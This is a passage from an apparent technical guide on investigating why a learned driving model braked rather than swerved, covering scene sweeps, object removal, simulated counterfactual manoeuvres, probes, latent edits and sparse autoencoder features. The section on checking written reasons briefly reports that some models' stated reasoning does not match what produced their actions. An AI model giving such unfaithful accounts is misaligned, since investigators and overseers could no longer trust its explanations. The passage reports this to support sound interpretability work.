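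If the switching speed does shift, the choice depends on grip or on something that goes with it, such as spray or a grey sky. This would count against a pure speed habit. It would not show that the network computes stopping distances, because a driver could also have learned from examples to steer earlier on roads that look wet. A shift of the predicted size, across combinations of speed and grip that training did not cover, would be better evidence. If nothing shifts, the driver probably doesn't use friction in this choice, provided that its sensors could pick up the difference. (Whether friction or speed can be read from its latent state is a separate matter.)

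A planner that learned from a known formula would be a good check on the method. Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explain While Planning*, trained one with an explicit collision rule. Their rule penalises a trajectory when the distance to another road user falls below

safe distance = 0.5 m + headway time × c + c² / (2a)

where *c* is the closing speed. The last term is the stopping distance. On a set of hard test scenes, this training together with five other rules raised the collision score from 87.0 to 92.1 and lowered the progress score from 92.7 to 90.1. Even here the car doesn't look up the rule while driving. The rule only shaped the weights, and a sweep would show how much of it survived. It contains a single value for the braking deceleration, so it gives the planner no reason to change its behaviour on a slippery road.

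Ye and colleagues also trained the planner to output a "pressure" for each of the six rules along with the trajectory. The pressure approximates how steeply the rule's cost would change if the trajectory moved a little. A high collision pressure means that small changes to the chosen path would sharply change the collision rule's cost. An investigator can treat high pressure as a warning, but it covers only small changes to the chosen path and does not compare that path with a swerve.

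### What human drivers do

A driver that learned by imitation may brake simply because people usually do. *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (Guo, Xie and Keyvan-Ekbatani, 2022) reviews studies of real driving and of driving simulators and reports that braking is the most common response to an imminent collision. Steering is less common, perhaps because the driver also has to consider the surrounding traffic. Few studies examine braking and steering together.

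Drivers seem to swerve more when they have somewhere to go. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, cite several studies in which drivers tended to move into an adjacent lane if it offered a way out. The free left lane in the running case offers one, so a learned driver that imitates people may not have learned to brake there.

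Schumann and colleagues at Delft University of Technology and Waymo built a computer model of a human driver. The model predicts how the situation might develop and searches for the plan whose expected outcome best fits its preferences, which include keeping its speed, staying in its lane, avoiding harsh control inputs and not crashing. It replans only once enough evidence has built up that its current plan is failing, so it responds with a human-like delay.

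In one test, the car ahead braked sharply, and the team ran each of 28 combinations of speed and gap 32 times. At low speeds the model mostly braked. At high speeds it tended to swerve, with or without braking, whatever the gap. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), it was more likely to brake without steering when the gap was longer. That speed is close to the crossover of 51.5 km/h, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the obstacle in this test was a moving car that slowed down.

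There is little human evidence for this pattern. Schumann and colleagues say existing studies of rear-end conflicts are not detailed enough to test the model's choice of manoeuvre, which they present as a prediction. Better data exist for an oncoming car that drifts into the driver's lane. In a simulator study at the University of Leeds, with 21 or 22 human runs for each version of the scenario, most drivers steered towards the opposite lane when the other car cut across at a steep angle, and towards the shoulder when it came only partly into their lane. At a medium angle, most drivers crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of its runs.

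Human habit and physics both favor steering more as speed increases, so if a world-model driver brakes at 40 km/h and swerves at 80 km/h, the pattern could have come from either. Varying the grip might separate the two explanations, but only if someone has also measured what people do on slippery roads.

Human reaction times also mean that logs of human driving can contain hardly any successful escapes from the position in the running case. In a 1977 test-track experiment that Lowe and Guvenç describe, drivers at 60 km/h had to steer around objects that appeared from behind a barrier, and took 0.8 to 1.0 seconds to begin. In that time the car covers 13 to 17 m. A person who first saw the obstacle at 20 m would have at most 7 m left, too little to brake or swerve successfully. An imitating driver must therefore have carried over whatever it does in that position from longer gaps or from crashes.

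Safety rules could also favour braking. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems and compares them with models of a careful and competent human driver. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) points out that these models avoid collisions by braking and would have to be extended to steer as well. A company that tuned its car against this benchmark might have given it a preference for braking that came from neither logs of human driving nor stopping distances.

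### Removing objects and editing the scene

Removing things from the picture can reveal causes that nobody suspected, whereas a sweep changes quantities the investigator has already thought of. *What Do They See?* (Panda, Maia and colleagues, 2026) applies this removal method to Alpamayo 1, an NVIDIA model that combines a vision-language model with a separate module for generating trajectories. Alpamayo 1 is not a world-model driver, but the method needs only input images and output trajectories.

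The team took one crowded front-camera image from each of 210 scenes in nuScenes. They removed one detected object at a time and had an image generator fill the hole with plausible background, which produced 3,062 pairs of images. They chose this over the simpler method of covering objects with black boxes because a network may react to the box itself. They then compared the average of the model's sampled trajectories before and after each removal.

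Removing a bus moved the average trajectory by 0.66 m, a truck by 0.51 m, a traffic light by 0.48 m, a person by 0.46 m and a car by 0.35 m. Removing a red light moved it by 0.76 m, compared with 0.23 m for a green one. Most of these results are reasonable, but in one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket. In others, a pedestrian who had already crossed the road had more influence than one stepping into the car's path.

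However, the rankings of individual objects were unstable. When the team repeated the whole procedure with three random seeds, only 39.7% of the objects in a scene's top three stayed in the top three, and 14.6% kept their exact place, so a single run that names the tennis racket as the cause is weak evidence. The averages for whole classes of objects use many more removals, though some classes are still small, such as buses, with 47 examples. The team also gave the model one still image and blanked out the other cameras, which is not how it normally drives.

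An investigator can reduce the noise by drawing many more trajectories for the scene of the incident, and can measure the noise that remains by changing only the seed and recording how far the average moves. An object counts as influential only if removing it moves the average clearly further than changing the seed does.

Panda and colleagues suggest that the results were also weak because scenes contain several cues for the same action. If two red lights and a pedestrian are all reasons to stop, removing any one of them changes little. The same problem arises with 1,000 similar training clips, and in both cases the remedy is to remove things in groups.

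Their measure has a further limitation for the question of braking or steering. A trajectory can move by half a metre because the car brakes slightly harder, without coming any closer to a swerve. The investigator should measure the change in the brake-steer margin instead. The edits should also be ones that affect the two options differently. Removing the obstacle removes the reason for both. More useful edits are:

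- Put a car in the left lane. If the margin hardly changes, the driver was not considering the free lane in the first place.
- Remove or add a car close behind. It makes hard braking riskier, so its presence should favour the swerve.
- Turn the broken lane marking into a solid line, which tests whether the driver treats the left lane as forbidden.
- Change the colour of the obstacle. This should have no effect, though the video generators that Kang and colleagues tested matched scenes by colour first.

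In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) cut all six camera images into small regions, without choosing objects in advance, and searched for the regions on which the planned trajectory depends. A set of regions scores well on sufficiency if the planner produces nearly the same trajectory when given only those regions, and on necessity if the trajectory changes a lot when only those regions are removed. The search uses the sum of both scores. It first ranks large groups of regions, then refines the ranking inside each group.

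They applied this to BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, three planners that turn camera images into a trajectory. Processing one image set took between 174 seconds (GenAD) and 1,270 seconds (UniAD), which is far too slow in a moving car but acceptable after an accident. A more exhaustive search was somewhat more accurate but took about four to five times as long.

Yang and colleagues then tested whether the pattern of influence could predict risky plans. They computed how concentrated the influence was overall, within each image and across the cameras. From these three numbers they predicted whether the planned path would overlap another road user in the recording, with an AUROC of about 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the number and spread of visible objects scored only 0.55 to 0.64. Plans that depended on a few small regions were riskier. The test was open loop,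 so no car drove the planned paths.

This finding is about the danger of a plan and doesn't explain why the planner preferred braking to steering. But the same search would work on the brake-steer margin instead of the trajectory, and would then find the image regions whose removal makes the preference disappear. If the search found a patch of shadow in the left lane, the investigator could test the shadow's effect with a realistic edit. This test is necessary because the search blanks out parts of the image, and a planner may behave strangely when parts are missing.

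### Forcing the other manoeuvre

After an incident in which the car braked, nobody knows how a swerve would have ended. A simulator can replay the situation with a different action, and Khanzada and colleagues did this for 606 situations in CARLA. An expert program with access to the simulator's records first drove each route. The team picked a moment just before the program responded to a hazard, then reran the route twelve times. In each rerun, they took control at that moment for 2.5 seconds and made the car accelerate, brake, steer left or steer right at one of three strengths, then returned control to the program.

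Clean comparisons were hard to get. Of the 2,467 situations the team started, 1,751 had all thirteen runs, and only 649 of these passed the check that the car had carried out the prescribed commands. The team also checked whether the runs already differed before the intervention, by testing whether a classifier could predict the manoeuvre from the seconds leading up to it. The best classifier was right 8.0% of the time, compared with 7.7% for guessing among thirteen options.

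However, the manoeuvres aren't pure braking and pure steering, because the expert keeps steering during forced braking. During forced steering, the car repeats the throttle and brake commands from the original drive, even when they no longer suit its new position. Because the expert always responded recognisably to the hazard, situations in which it failed to detect one are probably missing.

Forced manoeuvres help to show whether a bad choice came from the driver's world model or from another part of the system. Suppose the car in the running case braked and hit the obstacle, but a forced swerve from the same moment ends safely. The investigator then checks what the world model predicted for the swerve. If it predicted a crash, the world model was wrong. If it predicted a safe escape, the cause must be elsewhere, for example in the weights of the score or in the policy.

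Khanzada and colleagues also trained several small networks to predict such outcomes, though none of them drives. The best one at predicting paths received both the manoeuvre and the recent history of the drive, and it missed the car's true path by 2.2 m on average. Networks that received only the manoeuvre missed it by 4.9 m, and those that received only the history missed it by 4.2 m. But the best network's predictions for the thirteen outcomes of a situation had only about 65% of the real spread. In a planner, a fault like that would shrink the brake-steer margin, and small influences such as human-likeness could then determine the choice.

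Which manoeuvre was best depends on the measure. The team's measure gave equal weight to distance from others, progress and comfort. By this measure, a gentle stop was the best of the thirteen options in only 1% of the test situations. Stops would have done better if progress had not counted. An investigator who says the car should have swerved therefore has to state the measure used.

A second result shows why repeated runs matter. When the team let its predictor choose the manoeuvre, the average closest distance to other road users fell by 3.3 cm compared with the expert. The team could not tell whether this was a real reduction or noise, because it had not rerun the expert's drives often enough to know how much they vary.

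### Checking a written reason

Some driving models write down their reasoning before they act. Panda and colleagues warn that this text does not establish which objects affected the trajectory. They measured trajectories partly because a description can stay the same while the path changes, but they did not test the text itself. Yang and colleagues set written explanations aside for a similar reason, citing research on language models whose stated reasons were not what had produced their answers. More directly, the title of the 2026 paper *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* states a mismatch between what such models write and what they do. None of this shows how often written reasons fail for emergency braking and swerving.

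The investigator can still test the text the model generated during the incident. Suppose the text gave an occupied left lane as the reason for braking, but the recording shows that the lane was free. The statement is false, but it could still accurately report a perception error if the model misclassified a shadow as a car. If the investigator removes the shadow in the replay and the car now swerves, the model did brake because it detected a car in the left lane. If the car still brakes, the stated reason probably played no part.

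The driver's stated reason needs testing even when it is true. "Braking for an obstacle ahead" is correct but doesn't explain why the driver braked instead of moving into the free lane. If changing something the stated reason leaves out, such as the car behind, reverses the choice, that reason was at best incomplete.

If the model writes its reasoning before it acts, the investigator can also change the text. They keep the images the same, replace the model's sentence with "The left lane is free and the car should move over," and let the model continue from there. If the trajectory stays the same, the written reasoning had little influence on it. If the car swerves, the text can change the action, but the investigator still has to find out why the model wrote the original sentence.

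Think2Drive and WoTE don't output reasons for their actions. A separate language model could describe their behaviour afterwards, but it would be working from the same video as any other observer. Its explanation, like a human witness's, would be a hypothesis to test with replays and edits.

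## Probing whether the driver represents and uses physical quantities

Replaying an incident on roads with different grip shows whether the driver's choice depends on friction. If it doesn't, the encoder may have lost the difference between a wet road and a dry one, or the latent state may contain that difference but the policy does not use it. To separate these cases, the investigator has to look inside the network, usually with a probe trained on the latent state.

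### Building a probe and its controls

The investigator should probe for the quantities in the stopping and steering formulas: the car's own speed, the gap to the obstacle, the closing speed, the sideways clearance and the road's friction. The investigator should also probe for the gap minus the stopping distance, because a network can represent speed and gap without combining them.

Training a probe requires the true values, and road logs don't usually include friction, so most of the scenes must come from a simulator. The quantities also have to vary independently. People keep larger gaps at higher speeds, so in ordinary traffic a probe could predict the gap well from information about speed alone. The grid of 780 scenes from the earlier sweep avoids this problem because it combines every speed with every gap and every level of friction. The investigator runs each scene several times with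 different scenery and traffic, and saves the latent state just after the obstacle appears.

A linear probe then estimates the quantity *q* as

q̂ = w · s + b

where s is the latent state, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A small nonlinear probe, with one hidden layer, can find quantities that the network stores in a less direct form. It should stay small, because a large probe might work out the quantity by itself from whatever the latent state contains.

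The usual score is R², calculated on scenes that played no part in training the probe:

R² = 1 − Σ(q − q̂)² / Σ(q − q̄)²

Here q̄ is the mean of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always guesses the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. If the test speeds have a standard deviation of 20 km/h, an R² of 0.98 means a typical error of 20 × √0.02 = 2.8 km/h, and an R² of 0.5 means 14 km/h. The score also depends on how much the speeds vary across the test scenes. If the probe with an R² of 0.98 makes the same errors on scenes whose speeds have a standard deviation of only 5 km/h, its R² falls to 0.68. The investigator should therefore report the error in km/h as well.

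The test scenes must come from whole drives left out of the probe's training data, because a random split of frames would put near-copies of test frames into that data.

A probe can also score high simply because the quantity is in the model's input. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) probed world models of a robot arm for the force at its wrist. A model trained to predict force scored 0.88 on unfamiliar tasks, but an untrained copy with random weights scored 0.91. The force reading was among the inputs, and evidently even random weights preserved it. For the force 0.4 seconds later, the trained model scored 0.47 and the untrained one 0.38, so training had helped there. Probing for speed would have the same problem in a driver that receives the speedometer reading.

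The last comparison is with a probe on the raw inputs, which measures how much there was to find. If the cameras can't distinguish a wet road from a dry one, this probe fails too, and the driver's network is not to blame. With invented scores for friction, the possible results are:

| Latent state | Untrained network | Raw inputs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.92 | Training made friction easy to read |
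| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | The input passes straight through |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.92 | The network lost friction or stores it in a form the probe can't read |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | The sensors did not pick up friction |

### Speed and sideways motion in a scenario model

Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026), in *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, probed models that generate traffic scenarios for testing driving software. They used about 44,600 manoeuvres from German motorways in which a nearby vehicle moved into the test car's lane, left it or crossed it. The data give the vehicle's sideways position and speed at 100 time steps per manoeuvre. The team calculated 12 quantities for each manoeuvre, including the starting speed and the mean lateral rate (the sideways distance divided by the duration of the lane change).

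One of the models was a small recurrent network that reads a manoeuvre step by step and summarises it in 32 numbers. The team probed these numbers at three points in the sequence and, for comparison, probed a principal component analysis (a standard linear compression) of the complete raw trajectories. The table gives R² for four of the quantities.

| Quantity | Step 10 | Step 50 | Step 99 | Compressed raw trajectory |
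|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting speed | 0.984 | 0.837 | 0.554 | 1.000 |
| Starting sideways position | 0.982 | 0.571 | 0.131 | 0.996 |
| Final sideways position | 0.475 | 0.779 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Mean lateral rate | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.013 |

This network seems to represent speed but not sideways motion, though that conclusion may be wrong. If it were true of a driver, the investigator could use physics to explain the driver's braking but would have little basis for explaining its swerves that way.

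The last column makes this conclusion doubtful. The compressed raw trajectories contain the starting and final positions almost perfectly, but the lateral rate also scores only 0.013 there. This may be partly because a linear probe can't divide a distance by a duration. A few very short lane changes would also produce extreme rates, which weigh heavily in R². In the paper's test of its main model, a generator with ten latent numbers, a linear probe recovered the same quantity with an R² of 0.81, and a single principal component of the raw data reached 0.65. The low score in the recurrent test therefore probably has more to do with how the team measured the lateral rate there than with the network.

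The study is also limited as a guide to learned drivers. Its recurrent network doesn't choose manoeuvres, and because it takes no actions as input, Mammen and colleagues say it is not strictly a world model. Their probe tests also shuffled individual manoeuvres instead of holding out whole recordings, which can slightly inflate scores.

For a swerve, the investigator should probe for sideways clearance and sideways speed at the moment of decision, because averages over the whole manoeuvre depend on what happens after it. If a probe for clearance scored near zero on the driver's activations but 0.9 on the raw inputs, it would be hard to defend the claim that the car swerved because the left lane was wide enough.

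Before drawing that conclusion, the investigator should try other layers and a nonlinear probe. In the main model, the duration of the lane change scored 0.07 with a linear probe and 0.46 with a nonlinear one. The starting speed scored 0.98 in an early layer, below zero in a middle layer and 0.98 again at the end. The middle layer must still have contained the information, but in a form the linear probe couldn't read.

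### A readable quantity may have little effect

Even a high score shows only that a probe can extract the quantity. The policy has its own weights and may not use it. Tan and colleagues tested both extraction and use on the same frozen world models. In their simulator, PokeWorld, a robot finger pushes an object whose mass, drag and stiffness change between episodes while its appearance stays the same. The models have about five million weights and are trained to predict their own future latent states and sensor readings.

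To measure whether a prediction depends on a quantity, the team calculated a slope ratio:

S = change in the prediction per unit of the quantity / change in the true outcome per unit of the quantity

A model that follows the physics has a ratio of 1, and one that ignores the quantity has a ratio of 0. The team compared a standard model with two others. One had extra training targets that reveal each quantity directly, such as force divided by acceleration for mass. The other received the true values as inputs.

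| Quantity and prediction | Standard: R² | Standard: S | Extra targets: R² | Extra targets: S | True values given: R² | True values given: S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass, effect of a push | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Stiffness, peak force on contact | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Drag, distance after release | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The extra targets made mass and drag much easier to read, but the predictions changed far less. For mass, the predictions did not become more accurate. On a scale where 0 is exact and 1 means predicting no effect, the error for the push went from 0.68 to 0.72. Always predicting the average effect would have given an error of 0.51. Stiffness was both readable and used, which Tan and colleagues attribute to the models having to predict peak force during training.

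Drag produced the clearest mismatch between probe results and predictions. In a separate test on objects already sliding freely, the model with the better probe result made the worse predictions. A standard model predicted shorter slides for higher drag at almost exactly the right rate (a ratio of 1.04), although a linear probe recovered much less about drag than the raw observations contained. For the model trained with the extra targets, a probe read drag almost perfectly on the same slides, but the model wrongly predicted longer slides for higher drag.

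The latent state was not the main reason for the poor predictions of a push. The team froze the model with extra targets and trained new output layers on it. A layer that learned to predict each future separately had an error of 0.34, compared with 0.19 for one that learned the difference between two actions. A driver's output layers could likewise get the comparison between braking and swerving wrong even if its latent state contains the necessary physics.

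What a model has to predict also affects what a probe can find. When a model received touch readings but only had to predict its own latent states, the probe's R² for stiffness was −0.01. It was 0.43 when the model had to predict touch without receiving it, and 0.50 when the model both received and predicted touch. A network trained directly on the observations to estimate stiffness reached 0.78. Tan and colleagues explain that representing a quantity reduces the training error only if the quantity changes the average of what the model predicts.

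This could be a problem for friction. In ordinary traffic people brake gently, well within the grip of a wet road, so friction hardly changes what happens next. Representing friction would therefore do little to improve the predictions of a world model trained on such traffic. But PokeWorld is a two-dimensional world with small models, and a large video model may learn what a wet road looks like for other reasons.

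### Testing for a law instead of a quantity

A probe finds physical quantities, but a physical explanation usually also involves a law that connects them. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested for such a law in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, the 2025 study of planetary orbits described earlier. They fine-tuned the transformer on small new tasks whose correct answers depend on the true state of the planets, then examined how it generalized to new cases. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, its answers in those cases should be consistent with Newton's laws. The transformer failed this test because its force predictions implied a different law for each sample.

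The same test for driving would need a simulator that supplies the exact state of every scene, a law to test, and several small sets of labelled scenes. Suppose the law relates stopping distance to speed, and each set has 200 scenes with speeds from 30 to 60 km/h and a deceleration of 8 m/s². The investigator fine-tunes a copy of the driver's network on each set and has it predict the stopping distance at 90 km/h. The correct distance is 39 m, whereas a network that extrapolated linearly from the distances at 30 and 60 km/h would predict about 30 m. If the copies agree on 39 m, and copies trained on sets with varied grip also learn the right dependence on friction, the law is easy to learn from what the network already represents. The investigator should run the same tests on an untrained network and on one that receives the true speed and friction, for examples of poor and good results.

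The fine-tuned copies should have the same memory length as the driver in the car, because memory length affected what the orbit transformers of Liu, Sanborn and colleagues represented. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the test measures what the network can readily learn, and the driver in the car might still follow a habit.

### Editing a quantity in the latent state

To test what the car's own policy uses, the investigator can change a quantity in the latent state and measure the margin again. The simplest edit uses the weights of the linear probe:

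s′ = s + Δ · w / ‖w‖²

This is the smallest change to the latent state that raises the probe's estimate by Δ. But several directions in the latent state may allow an equally good estimate, and the policy may not respond to the one the probe happened to learn.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, took their edits from pairs of scenes instead. Their world model, a recurrent network with 192 numbers in its latent state, predicts the motion of two discs that can collide. The method has four steps:

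1. Run 1,024 pairs of scenes with the same history, in which the latest observation differs only in one velocity component of one disc, and record the difference between the two latent states.
2. Use a singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of these differences.
3. Fit a linear formula that turns the current state and a requested change of velocity into amounts along these directions.
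4. Add the result to the latent state once and let the model predict 12 steps without further observations.

Edits along one or two directions failed, but four were enough. The team then trained three new models and tested the edits in scenes with and without collisions. The edits passed in both kinds of scene in two models, but only in scenes with collisions in the third. Random edits of the same size failed in all three. One step after the edit, only about 2 to 3% of its effect remained in the four directions, and the rest had spread through the latent state. The directions can therefore be used to insert a new velocity, but they are not a separate store for it.

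The controls mattered most when Liu and Chen edited positions. Predictions after the position edit passed the basic accuracy test, but so did predictions after a random edit and after no edit, so passing the test did not show that the position edit had worked.

To test friction, the investigator would run pairs of scenes, one on a dry road and one on a slippery road, derive the directions from the differences, and apply the edit at the moment of decision. The stopping distance that the world model predicts under full braking then shows whether the model uses friction. Halving the grip should lengthen a stop from 60 km/h by 17.4 m, so if the predicted stop lengthens by only 1.7 m, the slope ratio is about 0.1. To find out whether the choice depends on friction, the investigator would compute the policy's margin from the edited state. In a driver like Think2Drive, this has to be done immediately,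 because the next observation, a tenth of a second later, may restore the dry road.

In some planners, an edit can affect the choice only through the predicted futures. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe one for navigation and robot tasks. It encodes an image of the goal, predicts the latent state at the end of each candidate sequence of actions, and prefers the sequence that ends closest to the goal:

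cost = ‖predicted final state − goal state‖²

A lower cost is better, so the margin here is the lowest cost among the steering sequences minus the lowest among the braking sequences. The investigator edits the starting state, repeats the rollouts with the same candidate sequences, and compares the margins from before and after the edit.

Trying edits of several sizes is best, since the response may not be proportional to the size of the edit. When Mammen and colleagues nudged one latent value at a time in their main model, even fourth-degree curves fitted the changes in speed and position only moderately well.

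None of these studies edited a driver and measured its choice of manoeuvre. Liu and Chen's model was also trained on sudden velocity changes, and it received positions and velocities as numbers. A driver trained on camera images may be harder to edit.

### Friction in the running case

Suppose that, in the running case, a probe predicts friction from the car's latent state with an R² of 0.90 on new drives, compared with 0.15 for an untrained copy. The car braked on a dry road, with a margin of +0.30. The investigator edits the latent state to lower the probe's estimate of the friction coefficient from 0.82 to 0.41. The margin becomes +0.29, but random edits of the same size move it by up to 0.03 in either direction, so the edit had no measurable effect.

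As in the friction sweep, 60 km/h is too fast for a good test at half the grip. The investigator therefore repeats the edit at 55 km/h, where the car would need 29.2 m to stop but only 19.3 m to steer clear. A driver that took friction into account would have good reason to switch, but again the margin hardly changes.

The investigator can conclude that the friction information changed by this edit did not influence the choice between braking and steering in these scenes. The explanation that the car braked because the road was dry then has no support. But the driver may still use friction. The latent state could encode it twice, for instance in the look of the surface and in the car's recent response to the brakes, and the policy might depend on the copy the edit missed. Friction could also affect how hard the car brakes, which the margin doesn't measure.

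The edit may also have produced a latent state outside the natural range. Slippery roads usually come with reflections, spray and slower traffic, so a state with low friction but none of these may be unlike any that occurred in training. The policy's output could then be arbitrary, and the investigator would learn little about real roads from whether the margin changed. The investigator can check this by measuring how far the edited state lies from the nearest states recorded on slippery roads and comparing that with the usual distance between those states.

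A better check copies a step from Liu and Chen. Before editing anything, they gave their model the changed velocity as an ordinary observation and confirmed that it predicted the right future. For the car, the investigator can render the same scene with a slippery-looking road and let the encoder produce the latent state. If the margin stays the same here too, the objection is much weaker for the speeds and surfaces tested. If the margin changes, the policy responds to something about the slippery road that the edit missed. That could be a second copy of friction or something nobody thought to probe, such as reflections. Finding an unprobed quantity would require a method that doesn't depend on naming it first.

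## Finding internal features that push towards braking or steering

An investigator can use a sparse autoencoder to find features without naming them in advance. This network rewrites the latent state as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the latent state that recurs across many scenes. The investigator names a feature by examining the scenes where it is active and testing how it affects the choice to brake or swerve.

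### How a sparse autoencoder separates mixed neurons

A network usually represents more quantities than it has neurons, the individual numbers in its latent state. As *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains for robots, each neuron then mixes parts of many quantities, and each quantity spreads over several neurons. Inspecting neurons one by one would be simpler, but it usually wouldn't isolate a single quantity.

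Suppose a layer has two neurons but represents three things. An obstacle ahead changes the neurons' values in the direction (1, 0), a wet road in the direction (0, 1), and a free left lane in the direction (0.6, 0.8). A high value of the first neuron could mean an obstacle or a free left lane.

A sparse autoencoder processes the neurons' values *x* in three steps:

1. The encoder computes one number per feature: a = E x.
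2. A selection rule keeps the *k* largest of these numbers and sets the rest, and any negative ones, to zero. The result is the code z.
3. The decoder rebuilds the original values from the code: x̂ = D z.

Training adjusts E and D to reduce the reconstruction loss, ‖x − x̂‖². The columns of D are the feature directions.

In the example, suppose x = (3, 4) and k = 1, and the encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction. This gives 3 for the obstacle, 4 for the wet road and 5 for the free lane. The rule keeps only the 5, and the decoder computes 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), so the loss is zero. A single feature, the free lane, now describes the activity of both mixed neurons.

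Adding an obstacle of strength 2 gives x = (5, 4). The encoder outputs 5, 4 and 6.2, and the rule again keeps only the free-lane feature. The decoder returns (3.72, 4.96), with a loss of 2.56, and the code no longer includes the obstacle. A larger *k* can keep both features, but if *k* is too large, the features start to mix again.

### Features in a single-camera planner

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) applied this method to a small planner they built for the purpose. It receives one front-camera image, four seconds of the car's past motion and a route instruction (straight, left or right). The planner combines these inputs in a vector of 384 numbers, which passes through four layers. From the final vector it generates 50 trajectories of five seconds each. A scoring network then predicts each trajectory's average distance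 from the human driver's path, and the planner picks the trajectory with the smallest predicted distance.

The planner has no world model. Its scores also measure only likeness to a human driver, so its brake-steer margin would show which manoeuvre it predicts to be closer to what a person would have done. (Low scores win here, so the investigator reverses the subtraction, as with LeWorldModel's costs.)

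The team trained the planner on 250,000 samples from WOD-E2E, Waymo's dataset of unusual and difficult scenes. On new scenes, its chosen path was 1.40 m from the human's on average, slightly closer than the paths of three comparable planners. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer, each with 384 features, at most 24 of which could be active at once. Since each autoencoder has no more features than its layer has dimensions, some features must still mix meanings if the planner represents more than 384 quantities.

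To find groups of related features, Gagvani and colleagues measured which features of the last layer tended to be active in the same scenes. They excluded features that were active in fewer than 0.5% or more than half of the 106,360 test scenes. Linking pairs of the remaining features whose activity had a correlation of at least 0.35 produced four clusters. The table describes the 50 scenes that activated each cluster most, with speed and braking in standard deviations from the average scene.

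| Cluster | Features | Speed | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on, slow or stopped | 64 | −1.04 | −0.52 |
| Left turn, slow | 36 | −1.07 | +2.00 |
| Straight on, fast | 34 | +0.98 | −0.30 |
| Right turn, slow | 27 | −1.04 | +1.12 |

The team could recover the route instruction from the most active cluster alone in 98.3% of scenes (99.8% for straight on, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns). The planner receives the instruction and the past speed as inputs, so this result is not very surprising. The clusters also depend on the threshold. At 0.20, nearly all the features merged into one cluster, but at 0.40 the four main clusters remained. None of the four represents an emergency stop or a swerve. If the planner has features for those, they are probably among the 97 that the clustering left out, among the rare ones the team set aside, or inside a broader cluster.

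The team also tested how much the features depend on the camera image. They ran 9,000 images through the planner, each with all three route instructions and two past motions, one for a stopped car and one for a car moving at about 21 km/h. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variance in the features, and its interactions with the other two inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining 67% came from the route instruction and past motion alone. These percentages would change with different past motions. In the running example, the car's instruction and past motion are the same whether it brakes or swerves, so the investigator is mostly interested in the 33% that involves the image.

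### Editing images and turning features up

To find features that respond to particular objects, Gagvani and colleagues edited camera images while keeping the past motion and the route instruction fixed. A vision-language model proposed one edit per scene, and an image generator made it. Of 1,000 scenes, 615 received an edit, including 193 in which a green light became red, 145 with an added pedestrian and 46 with an added stop sign. In one example, changing the light to red strongly changed a few features, and the planned path went from driving on to a full stop.

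Some edits failed. In one scene the generator added an oddly placed stop sign, warped the street and deleted parked cars, so nobody could tell which change had affected the features. In another, a clearly visible stop sign hardly shortened the path. The permitted edits covered only traffic lights, pedestrians and stop signs, so none tested the case for steering, as adding a car in the left lane would.

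The team next raised individual features in steps, to about two standard deviations above their normal values, and reran the rest of the planner. They tested each feature in the 64 scenes where it was most active. The strongest braking feature, number 137, increased braking by 0.72 standard deviations and did so in every scene. Feature 326 moved the end of the path sideways by 0.43 standard deviations, in the same direction in 95% of scenes. These are the best of 340 features, so their effects may be somewhat smaller in new scenes.

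Feature 137 increases braking, but it belongs to the cluster for fast, straight driving, whose top scenes contain slightly less braking than average. An investigator who named the feature after those scenes would call it "fast road" and might never suspect its effect on braking.

The results for other features were also mixed. The team compared how features responded to edits that should make a car stop with how turning up the same features affected braking. The two had the expected relationship in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance, and their correlation was only 0.17. During ordinary braking, the correlation between a feature's activity and braking had the same sign as the feature's effect on braking for only 57% of features. So an investigator has to measure a feature's effect on the choice, and can't infer it from when the feature is active.

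The experiments were open loop. The team also only turned features up, so the results don't show what happens when a feature is removed.

### Comparing features between candidate trajectories

In the planner of Gagvani and colleagues, one vector describes the whole scene, so the braking and steering trajectories share the same features. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) places its autoencoder later, just before the network scores the trajectories. It studies two existing planners without world models, GTRS and iPad, which have a separate vector for each candidate trajectory. An investigator can therefore compare the features of the best braking candidate directly with those of the best steering candidate. GTRS also predicts separate scores for collisions, drivable area, progress and other criteria.

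To measure what a feature contributes, they used two forms of patching, which means replacing an internal value and observing the output. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes the usual form, activation patching. In the running case, it would work as follows:

1. Run the planner on the original scene and save its features.
2. Run it on an edited scene with a car in the left lane.
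3. Run the edited scene again, but give one feature its value from the original scene.
4. Measure how far this moves the margin back towards its original value.

If it moves back most of the way, that feature carries much of the information about the left lane that affects the choice. However, every feature needs another run. Motzkus and Bernhard instead replaced each feature with its average over the dataset, which needs no edited scene.

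Attribution patching estimates the same effect without the extra runs:

estimated effect = slope of the score with respect to the feature × (feature's value − its average)

A single backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all features. Motzkus and Bernhard used this estimate to select candidates and then measured their effects exactly.

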